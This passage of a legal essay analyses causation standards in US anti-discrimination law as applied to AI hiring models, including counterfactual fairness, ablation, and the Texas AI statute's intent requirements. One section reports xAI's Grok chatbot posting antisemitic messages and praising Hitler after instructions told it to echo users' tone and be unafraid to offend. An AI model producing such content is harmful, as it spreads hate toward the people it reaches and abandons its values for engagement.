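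In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed a more demanding version of the test. It asks what the model would have predicted for this applicant if she had been a man all along, including whatever would have been different about her CV as a result. Write A for the trait, a for the applicant's actual value of it and a′ for another value, X for her other observed features, and Ŷ(a′) for the prediction the model would have made if her trait had been a′. The model is counterfactually fair to her if, for every possible prediction y and every a′:

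P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Given everything known about her, each prediction is as likely in the real world as in the world where her trait was different.

The earlier worked example shows how this differs from a name swap. Of 1,000 men, 100 had a career gap, and of 1,000 women, 400 did. The model, which was not given anyone's sex, predicted a 22% chance of hiring for people with a gap and 26% for people without one. Swapping the name of a woman with a gap would not change her prediction, but if she had been a man, she might not have had the gap. If everyone who would have a gap as a man would also have one as a woman, only 100 of the 400 women with gaps would still have one as men. There is then a three in four chance that her prediction would have been 26% instead of 22%, so the model is not counterfactually fair to her.

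The weak point of the but-for test is its counterfactual. Nobody can observe the same person as both a man and a woman, so the answer depends on a causal model that the data can only partly support.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, criticise audits that insert names into CVs because this can break the natural connections between a person's attributes. They built 60,800 CVs from American population statistics, covering five occupations, and split the effect of a trait on the score into parts. The total effect of changing a trait from x₀ to x₁ is the difference in average score:

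TE = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)]

Part of the effect is direct, and the rest passes through other features. Yu and colleagues divide the indirect part again. They call the effect that passes through education and experience "business necessity", and the effect that passes through names and addresses "redlining", after the practice of denying services to certain neighbourhoods. In the worked example, the model's average prediction is 1.2 points lower for women than for men. The direct effect is zero because sex is not one of the model's inputs, and the whole 1.2 points passes through career gaps.

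This is more useful to a court than a single gap, since it separates reasons an employer may be able to defend from reasons it probably cannot. But somebody has to decide where each feature belongs. A career gap could count as missing experience or as a proxy for motherhood, and the mathematics is the same either way. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other groupings are possible. They also designed their method with disparate impact in mind, so it measures how a trait affects the score, not why anyone built the model that way.

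### Changing the data, objective or instruction

A claimant who knows that a model's outputs depend on a person's sex still has to find out which decision caused this. The most direct method is ablation, removing one part of the system and rerunning it. Anyone with access to a model can delete an instruction and compare the outputs in minutes. Testing data or objectives is harder because the developer has to retrain the model, which can cost millions of dollars if the model is large. Retraining is practical for smaller models, and Obermeyer and colleagues did something very similar to ablation when they retrained a health algorithm with only the target changed.

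Because retraining involves chance, a single run with the suspect data and a single run without it may differ by luck. A careful investigator trains several models each way and compares their rejection rates. This gives a probability, which a court must compare with the "more likely than not" standard. Suppose the models trained with a career-gap penalty reject 60 of every 100 women like the claimant, and the models trained without it reject 40. If the penalty never helps anyone, 40 of the 60 would have been rejected anyway. The chance that the penalty made the difference for any one of the 60 is one in three, which is too low. To meet the standard, the penalty would have to more than double the rejection rate. A claimant can get stronger evidence if the investigator can recreate the exact model that rejected her, along with a version trained without the penalty, and run her application through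 both.

Where retraining costs too much, researchers can try training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples influenced an output. One family of methods, influence functions, calculates how the model's parameters would change if one example counted slightly more in training, and how that change would affect the output.

These estimates were not very reliable in 2025. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Zhe Li and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, who introduced a method called MAGIC that year, noted that existing estimates for large models often correlated only weakly with the actual effects of adding or removing data. MAGIC was much more accurate, but it traces the effect of each example through the entire training run, so an outsider would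 need the developer's data and settings to use it.

Overdetermination is another reason for caution. If 10,000 old hiring decisions all teach a model to prefer men, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so a method that scores examples separately may give each an influence near zero. The investigator has to remove them as a group. The influential examples may also look harmless, like the lists of numbers in the experiments on subliminal learning.

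A claimant also cannot avoid experiments by studying the model's past outputs, however large the record. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments work in its training environment. Some new patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far, but they lead it to prefer different treatments for the new patients. The researchers prove that in such cases past behaviour narrows down what the AI will do but may not fully determine it. For a hiring model, this is a reason to give the claimant's experts access to the system, so that they can change its inputs and ingredients themselves.

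### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI reported running "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the wording responsible for offensive posts by its chatbot, Grok. On July 8, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later xAI apologised and said that an update to code outside the language model had been live for 16 hours and had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions.

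xAI named three instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

If removing the instructions stopped the posts, the instructions were a but-for cause. The finding is plausible because the posts began after the update, but outsiders had little evidence to check it against. xAI did not publish how often Grok produced such posts with and without each line of the instructions, so its statement does not show whether every line was necessary or some were interchangeable.

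xAI also said that the problem was independent of the underlying model. An ablation of the instructions cannot establish that, because the model stays the same throughout. A model with different training might have received the same three lines and refused to praise Hitler. To find out, xAI would have had to keep the instructions and change the model. The users who wrote extremist posts for Grok to imitate may have been but-for causes too, just as both drivers were in the Supreme Court's car crash.

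The ablations don't show why the line about political correctness was written. Its writer may have wanted livelier replies, may have wanted to provoke people, or may conceivably have wanted the posts that resulted. Deleting the line would stop the posts in all three cases. xAI said that it intended Grok to be helpful and truthful and that the old instructions had returned by accident. If the return was accidental, nobody decided on July 7 to use them, and a claimant alleging harmful intent would need emails and witnesses to establish why somebody originally wrote them.

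### Changing the motive

In his dissent in *Gross*, Justice Breyer argued that the but-for test suits physical causes much better than motives. Suppose an employer dismisses someone both because he is old and because he wears loud clothes. A court has to ask what the employer would have done if its thoughts had been different, and the answer, Breyer wrote, "will often be far from obvious". The employee also knows less than the employer about what the employer was thinking. Breyer would have let the employee win by proving that age played a role, unless the employer proved that it would have dismissed him anyway. The majority replied that this choice belonged to Congress.

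AI makes Breyer's point stronger. The manager in the hiring example looked at 20 equally accurate versions of the model and shipped the one with a 12-point gap because he prefers men. To apply the test, a court has to decide what he would have done if he had not cared about applicants' sex. He might have shipped the first version he was given, which was the same one, or he might have looked for the smallest gap to avoid a lawsuit and shipped the version with a 3-point gap. Everything the claimant needs to know is in his head or his company's records, and under *Gross* a claimant in an age case bears the burden of proof throughout.

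If she succeeds, she still has to prove the second link, that the different version would have given her an interview. If the evidence makes each link 70% likely and the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 49%. Juries usually decide each element separately, so she could still win, but a judge who considered both links together might hesitate.

No inquiry into deeper motives is needed when a developer deliberately writes a rule that depends on sex, as in the Johnson Controls case. Under *Bostock v. Clayton County*, not knowing who the applicants are is no defence either. Justice Gorsuch gave the example of an employer whose application form has a single box to tick for anyone who is "either black or Catholic". The employer breaks the law if it rejects everyone who ticks the box, even if it never learns whether an applicant is black or Catholic.

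A developer who puts sex into a scoring formula and then hides applicants' sex from its own staff is in the same position. But the employer with the box set the rule intentionally. When training produces a rule that nobody chose and that depends on sex, the claimant must again prove what people wanted.

### Can race or sex change by itself?

Some scholars reject the instruction to change one thing at a time, because they do not think race or sex is one thing. Issa Kohler-Hausmann set out this objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy goes around New York made up as a white man. The usual test for discrimination treats race like the make-up, as a feature that can be removed while the person underneath stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a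 social category that consists of how a society ranks and treats people. Where someone lives, which schools they went to and what their name suggests are part of what race is, so the test cannot change someone's race and hold the rest of the person fixed.

Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann brought the argument to machine learning in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). Causal models such as the one behind counterfactual fairness draw sex as a separate variable with arrows leading to its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that some of those effects help to constitute sex as a social category. If part of being a woman in a given society is being the parent expected to stop work, then a career gap is not simply an effect of sex, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if sex changed while the gap stayed fixed.

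Robin Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann later applied the criticism to *Bostock* itself, in which an employer fired a man who was attracted to men. If a court changes his sex but keeps his attraction to men, he becomes a straight woman whom the employer would not have fired, so sex is a but-for cause. If the court changes his sex but keeps his homosexuality, he becomes a lesbian whom the employer would also have fired, so sex is not a but-for cause. The answer depends on what the court holds fixed, and the test has no rule for choosing. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a judgment about what counts as unfair treatment actually determines the result.

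The majority in *Bostock v. Clayton County* answered the second comparison by arguing that Title VII protects individuals. An employer that fires both gay men and lesbians treats men and women alike as groups, but it cannot apply its rule to anyone without taking that person's sex into account. This is a good reason to prefer the first comparison, but, more or less as the critics say, it comes from the statute's purpose and wording rather than the but-for test.

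The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin gave a different reply in 2011, proposing that researchers study the effect of a perceived trait rather than the trait itself. An experimenter cannot change a person's race, but can change what a decision-maker sees. This reply works especially well for AI, because a hiring model's only information about an applicant is the file, and an auditor can edit any part of it. Anyone with access to the model can check whether it gives the same CV a lower score under a different name.

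The critics can accept that and still ask why the name counts as race and the neighbourhood does not. Choosing what to edit requires a view about what race is, and an auditor who edits only the name will clear a model that discriminates by postcode. The objection is therefore strongest against counterfactual fairness and methods like that of Yu and colleagues, which have to separate a trait from its effects. It is weaker against a name swap if the auditor claims to have tested only the name. It hardly affects the other two counterfactuals, because an engineer can delete an instruction, and a court can ask what a manager would have done without his prejudice, without imagining that any applicant had a different race or sex.

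## The motivating-factor test and mixed motives

A claimant who uses the motivating-factor test has to prove only that prejudice was one of a manager's reasons for a decision, not what he would have decided without it. If that still matters, his company has to prove it. Lawyers call a decision made for both lawful and unlawful reasons a mixed-motive decision, and the rules for such decisions started with a case about free speech.

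### Mt. Healthy and Price Waterhouse

In February 1971 Doyle, an untenured teacher in an Ohio school district, told a radio disc jockey about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress, and the station reported it as news. Doyle had also argued with cafeteria staff, sworn about students and made an obscene gesture to two girls. The school board declined to renew his contract, and the superintendent's letter gave the radio call and the gesture as reasons. A trial judge held that the call was protected speech and ordered the board to take Doyle back because the call had played a "substantial part" in its decision.

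In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that last step. Under the trial judge's rule, a teacher whom the board had ample reason to drop could save his job by making a protected phone call. The Court held that Doyle first had to show that his call was a "motivating factor" in the board's decision. The board could then avoid liability by proving that it would probably have dropped him even without the call.

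Title VII cases had involved mixed motives before *Mt. Healthy*, but according to Belton's *Mixed-motive Cases in Employment Discrimination Law Revisited*, courts began to analyse such cases as a separate category under the employment statutes only after that decision.

The leading Title VII case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins was a senior manager at an accounting firm with 662 partners, seven of them women. In 1982 she was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership. She had played a key part in winning a $25 million State Department contract, and the trial judge found that no other candidate that year had a comparable record of winning major contracts. The firm admitted 47 candidates, rejected 21 and put 20, including Hopkins, on hold.

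Her supporters and opponents agreed that she could be harsh with staff. But one partner called her "macho" and another suggested "a course at charm school". The partner who explained the decision to her advised her to "walk more femininely", wear make-up and have her hair styled. The trial judge found that the complaints about her manner were genuine and that stereotypes about women had also influenced the decision.

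Six justices agreed that the firm now had to prove it would have put her on hold anyway. They also agreed that the ordinary "more likely than not" standard was enough, whereas the lower courts had demanded clear and convincing evidence. They disagreed about the reasoning:

- Justice Brennan, writing for four justices, would shift the burden whenever sex played a motivating part. To decide whether it had, he imagined asking the employer for its reasons at the moment of the decision. If a truthful answer would include the fact that the candidate was a woman, sex was a motivating factor.
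- Justice White would have followed *Mt. Healthy*. He would have accepted an employer's credible testimony about what it would have done, where Brennan expected objective evidence in most cases.
- Justice O'Connor thought Title VII required but-for cause. She would shift the burden only if the claimant had direct evidence that the decision-makers had relied substantially on her sex.

Brennan also explained why he did not read "because of" as meaning but-for cause. If two forces push an object and either alone would have moved it, neither is a but-for cause of the movement. He wrote that it would be absurd to conclude that nothing caused it.

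### What Congress changed in 1991

After *Price Waterhouse*, an employer could avoid all liability by proving it would have made the same decision anyway. Congress ended that complete defense for Title VII discrimination claims in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(m), which Justice Thomas quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* (2003), an employer breaks the law if a trait that Title VII protects was "a motivating factor for any employment practice", even if the employer had other reasons.

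Many courts kept O'Connor's demand for direct evidence until *Desert Palace*. Caesars Palace fired Catharina Costa, the only woman in her warehouse job, after she and a male colleague had a physical fight in a lift, but suspended him for only five days. His disciplinary record was clean and hers was not, but she had evidence that supervisors punished her more harshly than men for the same conduct and used or tolerated sex-based slurs against her. The justices unanimously held that circumstantial evidence can be enough to prove that sex was a motivating factor. This helps claimants against developers, who are unlikely to write down that they want a model to reject women.

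A mixed-motive claim under Title VII now has four steps:

1. The claimant proves that her sex was probably one of the reasons for the practice.
2. If she succeeds, the employer has broken the law, whatever its other reasons were.
3. The employer can then use the same-decision defence, by proving that it would probably have taken the same action without that reason.
4. If the defence fails, all the usual Title VII remedies are available. If it succeeds, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-5(g)(2)(B) limits what the court can order.

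If a claimant proves that an unlawful motive contributed to a decision, but the employer proves it would have made the same decision anyway, the court may declare that the employer broke the law, order it to change its conduct, and award the claimant her lawyers' fees for that part of the case. It cannot award her damages or back pay, or order the employer to hire or promote her.

Hopkins's case also shows how demanding the third step can be. Brennan wrote that an employer must show that its lawful reasons at the time would have led it to the same decision by themselves. It cannot rely on a lawful reason that did not motivate it then, however good. When the case went back to the trial judge, the firm could not prove that its lawful reasons were enough, and he ordered it to make Hopkins a partner.

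### The contributing-factor test

Some whistleblower laws are even more generous to employees. Trevor Murray worked at the bank UBS, where he wrote research for clients, and securities rules required him to certify that it was independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant it. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, recommended removing him, and UBS fired him. Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, and a jury awarded him $903,300.

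Under that law, Murray had to prove only that his report was a "contributing factor" in the firing. UBS then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Murray did not also have to prove "retaliatory intent", which it took to mean something like animosity. Treating an employee worse because he blew the whistle is enough, even if the employer feels no hostility toward him.

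The case then returned to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, where a divided panel threw out the verdict for a different reason (*Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority held that whistleblowing must actually have helped cause this firing, not merely be the sort of thing that leads to firings. As an example of an effect that would not count, it described a company that fires a whistleblower for other reasons but consults a lawyer first because it fears a lawsuit.

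According to Murray's petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), eight appeals courts had adopted the definition the panel rejected. SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Court declined to hear the case. The meaning of "contributing factor" therefore still depends on where an employee sues.

Although these rulings do not govern discrimination claims, the appeals court's distinction is useful in analyzing such claims, because an audit's averages cannot show that a model marked down a particular woman.

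### Which test governs which claim

Congress and the courts have not applied one test to all discrimination.

| Claim | Test | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Race, colour, religion, sex or national origin under Title VII | Motivating factor, with limited remedies if the same-decision defence succeeds | Settled by the 1991 Act |
| Retaliation under Title VII | But-for | Settled by *Nassar* |
| Age in employment | But-for | Settled by *Gross*, though a looser rule covers federal government jobs |
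| Disability in employment | But-for in most appeals courts that have ruled since *Gross* | Unsettled: no Supreme Court ruling |
| Race in contracts under section 1981, part of the Civil Rights Act of 1866 | But-for | Settled by *Comcast* |
| Housing | Often motivating factor | Unsettled: the statute says "because of", which the Court has read as but-for elsewhere |
| Credit | Unclear | Unsettled: few rulings on mixed motives |
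| Equal protection (government bodies) | Usually motivating factor, with a complete same-decision defence | Mostly settled, but some courts require but-for cause from public employees |

The rule for disability claims is uncertain because the Americans with Disabilities Act borrows Title VII's section on remedies but does not repeat its sentence about motivating factors. A separate disability law for federally funded programmes uses the stricter phrase "solely by reason of".

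One developer can therefore face several tests over one model. Suppose a manager adds a penalty for applicants who graduated before 2000, partly because he wants younger staff and partly because he thinks recent graduates know newer software. An older applicant who sues over age must prove that the manager would not have added the penalty if he had not wanted younger staff. Suppose instead that the manager uses almost identical code to penalise graduates of historically Black colleges, partly because of race and partly because he thinks they live too far from the office. A Black applicant suing under Title VII need only prove that race was one of the manager's reasons.

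The test can differ even when the trait is the same. Derek Mobley sued Workday for race discrimination under both Title VII and section 1981. Judge Lin dismissed his intent claims, but if they had reached a jury, it would have had to apply the motivating-factor test to the Title VII claim and the but-for test to the section 1981 claim. If the jury had found that race was one reason for a rejection that would have happened anyway, Mobley would have won under Title VII, without damages, and lost under section 1981. Claimants still have good reason to use both laws, because Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages at $300,000 per claimant, even against the largest employers, and section 1981 has no cap.

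The dissenters in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nassar* ruling complained that the majority had driven "a wedge between the twin safeguards" against discrimination and retaliation. Their complaint has some force, because an engineer who objects to a biased model and then loses her job may sue for both sex discrimination and retaliation, and the jury will have to judge the same managers' motives by two standards.

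### Several reasons for one design decision

Developers rarely make a design decision for a single reason. Suppose the hiring model's developer adds a penalty for career gaps. The penalty makes the model slightly more accurate, it costs nothing because the data already include employment dates, and the team can finish it before the launch. Two customers have also asked for help reducing staff turnover. The manager who approves the penalty has all these reasons, and he also wants fewer mothers in the workforce.

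If the manager had been asked Brennan's imaginary question when he approved the penalty, a truthful answer would have included the wish for fewer mothers. The court does not have to rank his reasons or work out what he would have done without one of them. To avoid damages, a developer that Title VII covers as the employer's legal agent may later have to prove that accuracy, cost, speed and customer demand would have led the manager to approve the penalty anyway.

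The timing of the evidence matters. If the manager approved the penalty in March and the team discovered in June that it improved accuracy, accuracy was not one of his reasons for approving it. The June result could support a later decision to keep the penalty, but a claimant rejected in April could object that it came too late to justify that rejection.

The outcome is less clear if the model would have rejected the same women without the penalty. The statute requires sex to be a motivating factor "for any employment practice". A claimant could argue that screening applicants with the penalty is a practice, and that sex was one reason for it. The developer could reply that the practice she is challenging is her rejection, and that the penalty played no part in it. Brennan's opinion gives the developer some support, because it required Hopkins to prove that the firm had actually relied on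 her sex in its decision. On that reading, even the motivating-factor test requires a claimant to show that the biased design played some part in her own rejection.

### Decisions by a team

Suppose five people review the penalty and vote four to one to keep it, and one of the four wants fewer mothers hired. If he had voted against it, the penalty would still have survived, three to two. His bias was therefore not a but-for cause of the result, unless he persuaded others. Whether it was a motivating factor depends on whether a committee can have a reason that only one member holds.

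Brennan answered this by pointing out that Price Waterhouse had asked its partners for comments on Hopkins, relied heavily on them and done nothing to disclaim the sexist ones. He did not decide it by counting votes. Of the 32 partners who commented, 13 supported her, eight opposed her, three wanted to put her on hold and eight said they did not know enough. The Policy Board, which made the decision, read the comments rather than simply tallying them, and some of the stereotyped remarks came from her supporters.

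A design review can work similarly. If the biased reviewer writes in the shared document that the penalty will "thin out the mothers", and the others rely on his review without objecting, the claimant has a case like Hopkins's. If the team leader rejects the remark and has someone else redo the review, the company can argue that it did not rely on the biased one. If the reviewer votes without telling anyone his reason, the other three have acted only on their own lawful reasons. The claimant would then come close to combining one person's malice with other people's innocent decision, an approach the Supreme Court doubted in *Staub*.

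The jury in Murray's case had the same difficulty. During deliberations it sent the judge a note asking, "What is UBS here?" It wanted to know whether UBS meant the person with the final say or everyone who had contributed, formally or informally, and whether someone who merely declined to fight for Murray counted. The judge told the jury to consider whether anyone who knew of Murray's reports had, because of them, affected the decision in any way. But the Second Circuit found "affect in any way" too broad, so the judge's answer is a poor guide for other courts.

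### When an automated search picks the model

Developers often let software choose among possible models. The software might train 200 versions with different features and settings, then select the most accurate. It has no motive in the legal sense, so a court would have to look at the motives of the people who decided which features to include, what counted as the best result, and whether to release the selected model.

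If those people cared only about accuracy, sex was not one of their reasons, even if the winning model uses proxies for it. A rejected woman would have to rely on disparate impact. But a manager could influence the search without choosing a model himself. Suppose he checks the results after 40 versions, sees that the leading model recommends few women, and stops the search because he likes that result. The log may show only that somebody stopped the search early.

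An automated search could make the same-decision defence unusually easy to test. The developer could run the remaining 160 versions and see whether the same model still won, whereas Price Waterhouse could not rerun its Policy Board without the sexist comments. Even if the same model won, that would not settle the question, because an unbiased manager might have noticed how few women it recommended and refused to ship it. If the developer had not kept the data and settings needed for a rerun, the uncertainty would count against it, because it has the burden of proof. Brennan, quoting an earlier ruling, explained that this is fair because an employer that acts on an illegal motive has itself created the risk that nobody can separate its legal reasons from its illegal ones.

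### When the preference belongs to a customer

A developer with no prejudice of its own may still build a discriminatory model because a customer wants one. Suppose an employer says that its clients prefer salesmen to saleswomen, and the developer adjusts the model to reject women in order to keep the contract. The developer's motive is money, but it makes that money by rejecting women, so a truthful account of its reasons would have to include the applicants' sex.

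The EEOC takes a similar view of employers. In guidance on diversity programmes quoted in Mondaq's *DOJ and EEOC Issue Guidance Regarding Unlawful DEI-Related Discrimination*, it calls decisions based on clients' or customers' discriminatory preferences "just as unlawful" as those based on an employer's own. It also rejects any exception for business necessity when a protected trait motivated the decision. The guidance is the agency's interpretation and does not bind courts. The rule would apply to a developer only if the developer counted as the employer's legal agent.

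If the employer asks the developer to penalize career gaps and mentions only staff turnover, the developer may believe that turnover is the real reason. The hidden wish to hire fewer women is then the employer's motive alone, and a claimant could sue the employer over it.

Some tools adapt to each customer automatically. If a recruiter keeps skipping women's profiles, the model may learn to show him fewer of them, even though nobody at the developer has read his preference or passed it on. The recruiter's choices may be discriminatory, but the developer's staff don't act for a discriminatory reason unless they find out what the tool has learned and keep it because it shows him fewer women.

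### Liability where the motive changed nothing

The main argument for the motivating-factor test is that people act for several reasons and often cannot say afterwards which one was decisive. Under the but-for test, a developer with a strong business case for a feature could add it partly to keep women out and face no liability for intentional discrimination. The motivating-factor test lets a court condemn that decision without reconstructing the developer's thoughts.

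The objection to the motivating-factor test is that it can make a company liable even when the bad motive didn't change the decision. Large teams make this more likely. If 20 people contribute to a design and each independently has a 2% chance of having a discriminatory reason, the chance that at least one of them does is about 33%. Both inputs are invented, and real colleagues influence one another. Still, a rule that counted every contributor's private reasons would catch many decisions that would have been the same without them. Courts can reduce this risk by requiring, as Brennan did, that the decision-makers actually relied on the biased reason.

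Limited remedies address much of the remaining concern. In *Mt. Healthy*, the justices worried that a teacher could end up better off for having made a protected phone call. A woman whose employer proves the same-decision defence gets no job and no damages, so she gains little from the employer's bad motive. The worry was also weaker in her case because a teacher can choose to phone a radio station to protect his job, while a woman doesn't choose her sex to gain a legal advantage.

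The compromise still burdens both sides. A company that would have made the same decision anyway may have to pay the claimant's lawyers and change a useful model. A court could reduce the second burden by ordering unbiased staff to reconsider the penalty instead of banning it outright. Claimants can struggle to find a lawyer, because a successful defence removes the damages that might have paid for the case, and the judge can refuse to award fees.

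An order to change a model can help far more people than an order about one promotion, because the model may go on to screen thousands more applicants. But if the company has shown that it would have built the same model without the bad motive, removing the motive may not help any of them get an interview.

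## The sole-intent test and the Texas AI statute

Under the sole-intent test, a company is not liable if it had any aim besides the unlawful one, whereas under the motivating-factor test a single unlawful reason can make it liable. Few American civil laws are as lenient as the sole-intent test, but Texas adopted it for part of its AI statute, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. Governor Greg Abbott signed the act on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) says the act applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state.

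### What each ban requires

The bans, in chapter 552 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, use five different phrases for the required state of mind.

| Harm | Who must comply | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime (552.052) | Anyone | "intentionally aims to" |
| Giving people social scores that lead to unfair treatment (552.053) | Government bodies | "with the intent to" |
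| Identifying people from biometric data, in breach of their rights (552.054) | Government bodies | "for the purpose of" |
| Impairing federal constitutional rights (552.055) | Anyone | "with the sole intent" |
| Unlawful discrimination (552.056) | Anyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | "with the intent to" |
| Producing child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes (552.057(1)) | Anyone | "with the sole intent" |
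| Sexual text chats in which the AI imitates a child (552.057(2)) | Anyone | "intentionally" |

The "sole intent" requirement applies to only part of the chapter, and section 552.056, which covers discrimination, does not include it. A manager who penalises career gaps partly to hire fewer mothers and partly to reduce staff turnover has the intent that section 552.056 requires, and his interest in turnover is no defence. Courts usually presume that lawmakers who put a word in one section and left it out of the next did so on purpose.

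The bill's history strengthens that presumption. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as Capriglione filed it in the Texas House in March 2025, already required "sole intent" for sexual images but only "intent" for discrimination. The legislature rewrote much of the bill over the next three months but never added "sole" to the discrimination ban.

Even specialists can mix up the statute's wordings. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, describe the discrimination ban correctly but list chatbots that imitate children under "sole intent". Those chatbots come under the second half of section 552.057, which doesn't require sole intent.

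The difference matters most to a developer with a commercial reason for doing harm. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot to persuade users to buy illegal drugs, and dealers pay it a commission. The company violates section 552.052 because it aims to encourage crime, whatever other aims it has.

### From a duty of care to a ban on bad intent

The first version of the act would have covered unintentional discrimination. *Texas House Bill HB1709* (Capriglione, 2025) would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. The duty would have applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit.

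| | HB 1709 | Chapter 552 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | Ban on acting with intent |
| Yearly impact assessments | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Illegal sexual images | Ban on any system "capable of producing" them | Ban on systems built with that sole intent |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Fine for an unfixed but fixable violation | $50,000 to $100,000 for most duties | $10,000 to $12,000 |

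The definition of "substantial factor" in HB 1709 made the bill less sweeping than it looks. To qualify, a model's output had to be likely to change the decision and had to weigh more than any other factor. This definition is harder to meet than the but-for test, which a minor factor can satisfy. An employer whose recruiters gave more weight to an interview than to the model's score could have argued that its model was not high-risk.

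The bill resembled a 2024 Colorado law, and free-market groups attacked it as a "blue-state model that hampers innovation", according to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*. Capriglione, a Republican, at first defended it, saying that biased algorithms and censorship were reasons to demand accountability. In March 2025 he dropped it and filed HB 149, which became the act. The director of the legislature's technology caucus said the new bill better reflected what various groups had told its sponsors.

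"We didn't want to be overburdensome," Capriglione said after the signing, in IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. He said he wanted to protect people from the biggest harms and had listened to industry. He contrasted Colorado's regulation of high-risk uses with a Texas law aimed at misuse. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested another possible reason for a milder law. Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and a milder Texas law might have helped persuade it not to pass the ban.

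Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute, who had criticised HB 1709, called its replacement, HB 149, a "sensible course correction". Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University told Pluribus News that it was a far more minimalist approach to AI safety. In the Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025), Kevin Welch, president of the digital-rights group EFF-Austin, praised its focus on "real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios". Some conservatives still thought it went too far. Texas Policy Research had urged lawmakers to vote against the bill unless they amended it substantially, because of its cost and the growth in regulation, according to the group's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*. The House gave its final approval by 121 votes to 17, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025).

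In place of the constitutional-rights ban, the March bill had a broader section. It would have outlawed AI systems that intentionally discriminate against political viewpoints and stopped online platforms from using AI to restrict users' political speech. Babwah Brennen objected that the U.S. Supreme Court had more or less rejected such rules for social media. By the end of April, the present ban, with its "sole intent" wording, had replaced that section. The change made the ban much easier to defend in court, but also much harder to violate.

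### The causation test for discrimination

Section 552.056 applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system intending to discriminate against a protected group, if the discrimination would violate "state or federal law". The section has no causation test of its own, so the test under the law that the discrimination would violate probably determines how large a part the protected trait has to play.

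For hiring in Texas, that other law can be the state's Labor Code. Section 21.125 makes an employment practice unlawful if a protected trait was "a motivating factor" for it, even if the employer had other reasons. Unlike the equivalent sentence in Title VII, it also covers age and disability. An older applicant suing under federal law must prove that age was a but-for cause of her rejection. In a case about the same hiring model, the Texas attorney general could rely on the Labor Code and need to prove only that age was one of the reasons.

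An employer that succeeds with the same-decision defence still violates the Labor Code, as it would Title VII. The attorney general could therefore argue that the defence does not protect a developer from a penalty under chapter 552. The developer could answer that a law about intent should not punish it for a design it would have chosen anyway. The wording favours the attorney general, since section 552.056 depends on the developer's actual intent and not on what it would have done without that intent.

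A developer might also object that the Labor Code regulates employers and that the developer doesn't employ the applicants. Chapter 552 applies more broadly, to "a person", but the discrimination still has to violate some law. The objection fails if the developer is the employer's legal agent, because the Labor Code's definition of an employer includes agents. The objection is stronger if the developer sells a general-purpose model and has no part in hiring.

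Section 552.056 is in one respect easier to violate than any of the laws it borrows from, because the state does not have to prove that anyone was harmed. The manager's penalty for career gaps, for example, changed nothing, because the model would have rejected the same women anyway. A rejected woman would therefore struggle to prove that the design caused her rejection, but the attorney general has to prove only that the manager's motive led to the design. The state cannot, however, collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed.

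### Disparate impact and broad construction

Under section 552.056(c), a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". The gap between men's and women's interview rates in the hypothetical hiring case would therefore not prove a violation on its own. It would still be evidence, and together with an email in which a manager welcomes the gap, it could help show that he wanted it.

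This adds little to the law of intent, since the Supreme Court had already ruled in *Feeney* that even an inevitable effect on women did not prove a wish to harm them. But it prevents the attorney general from bringing a pure disparate-impact case under chapter 552. It does not affect such claims under other laws.

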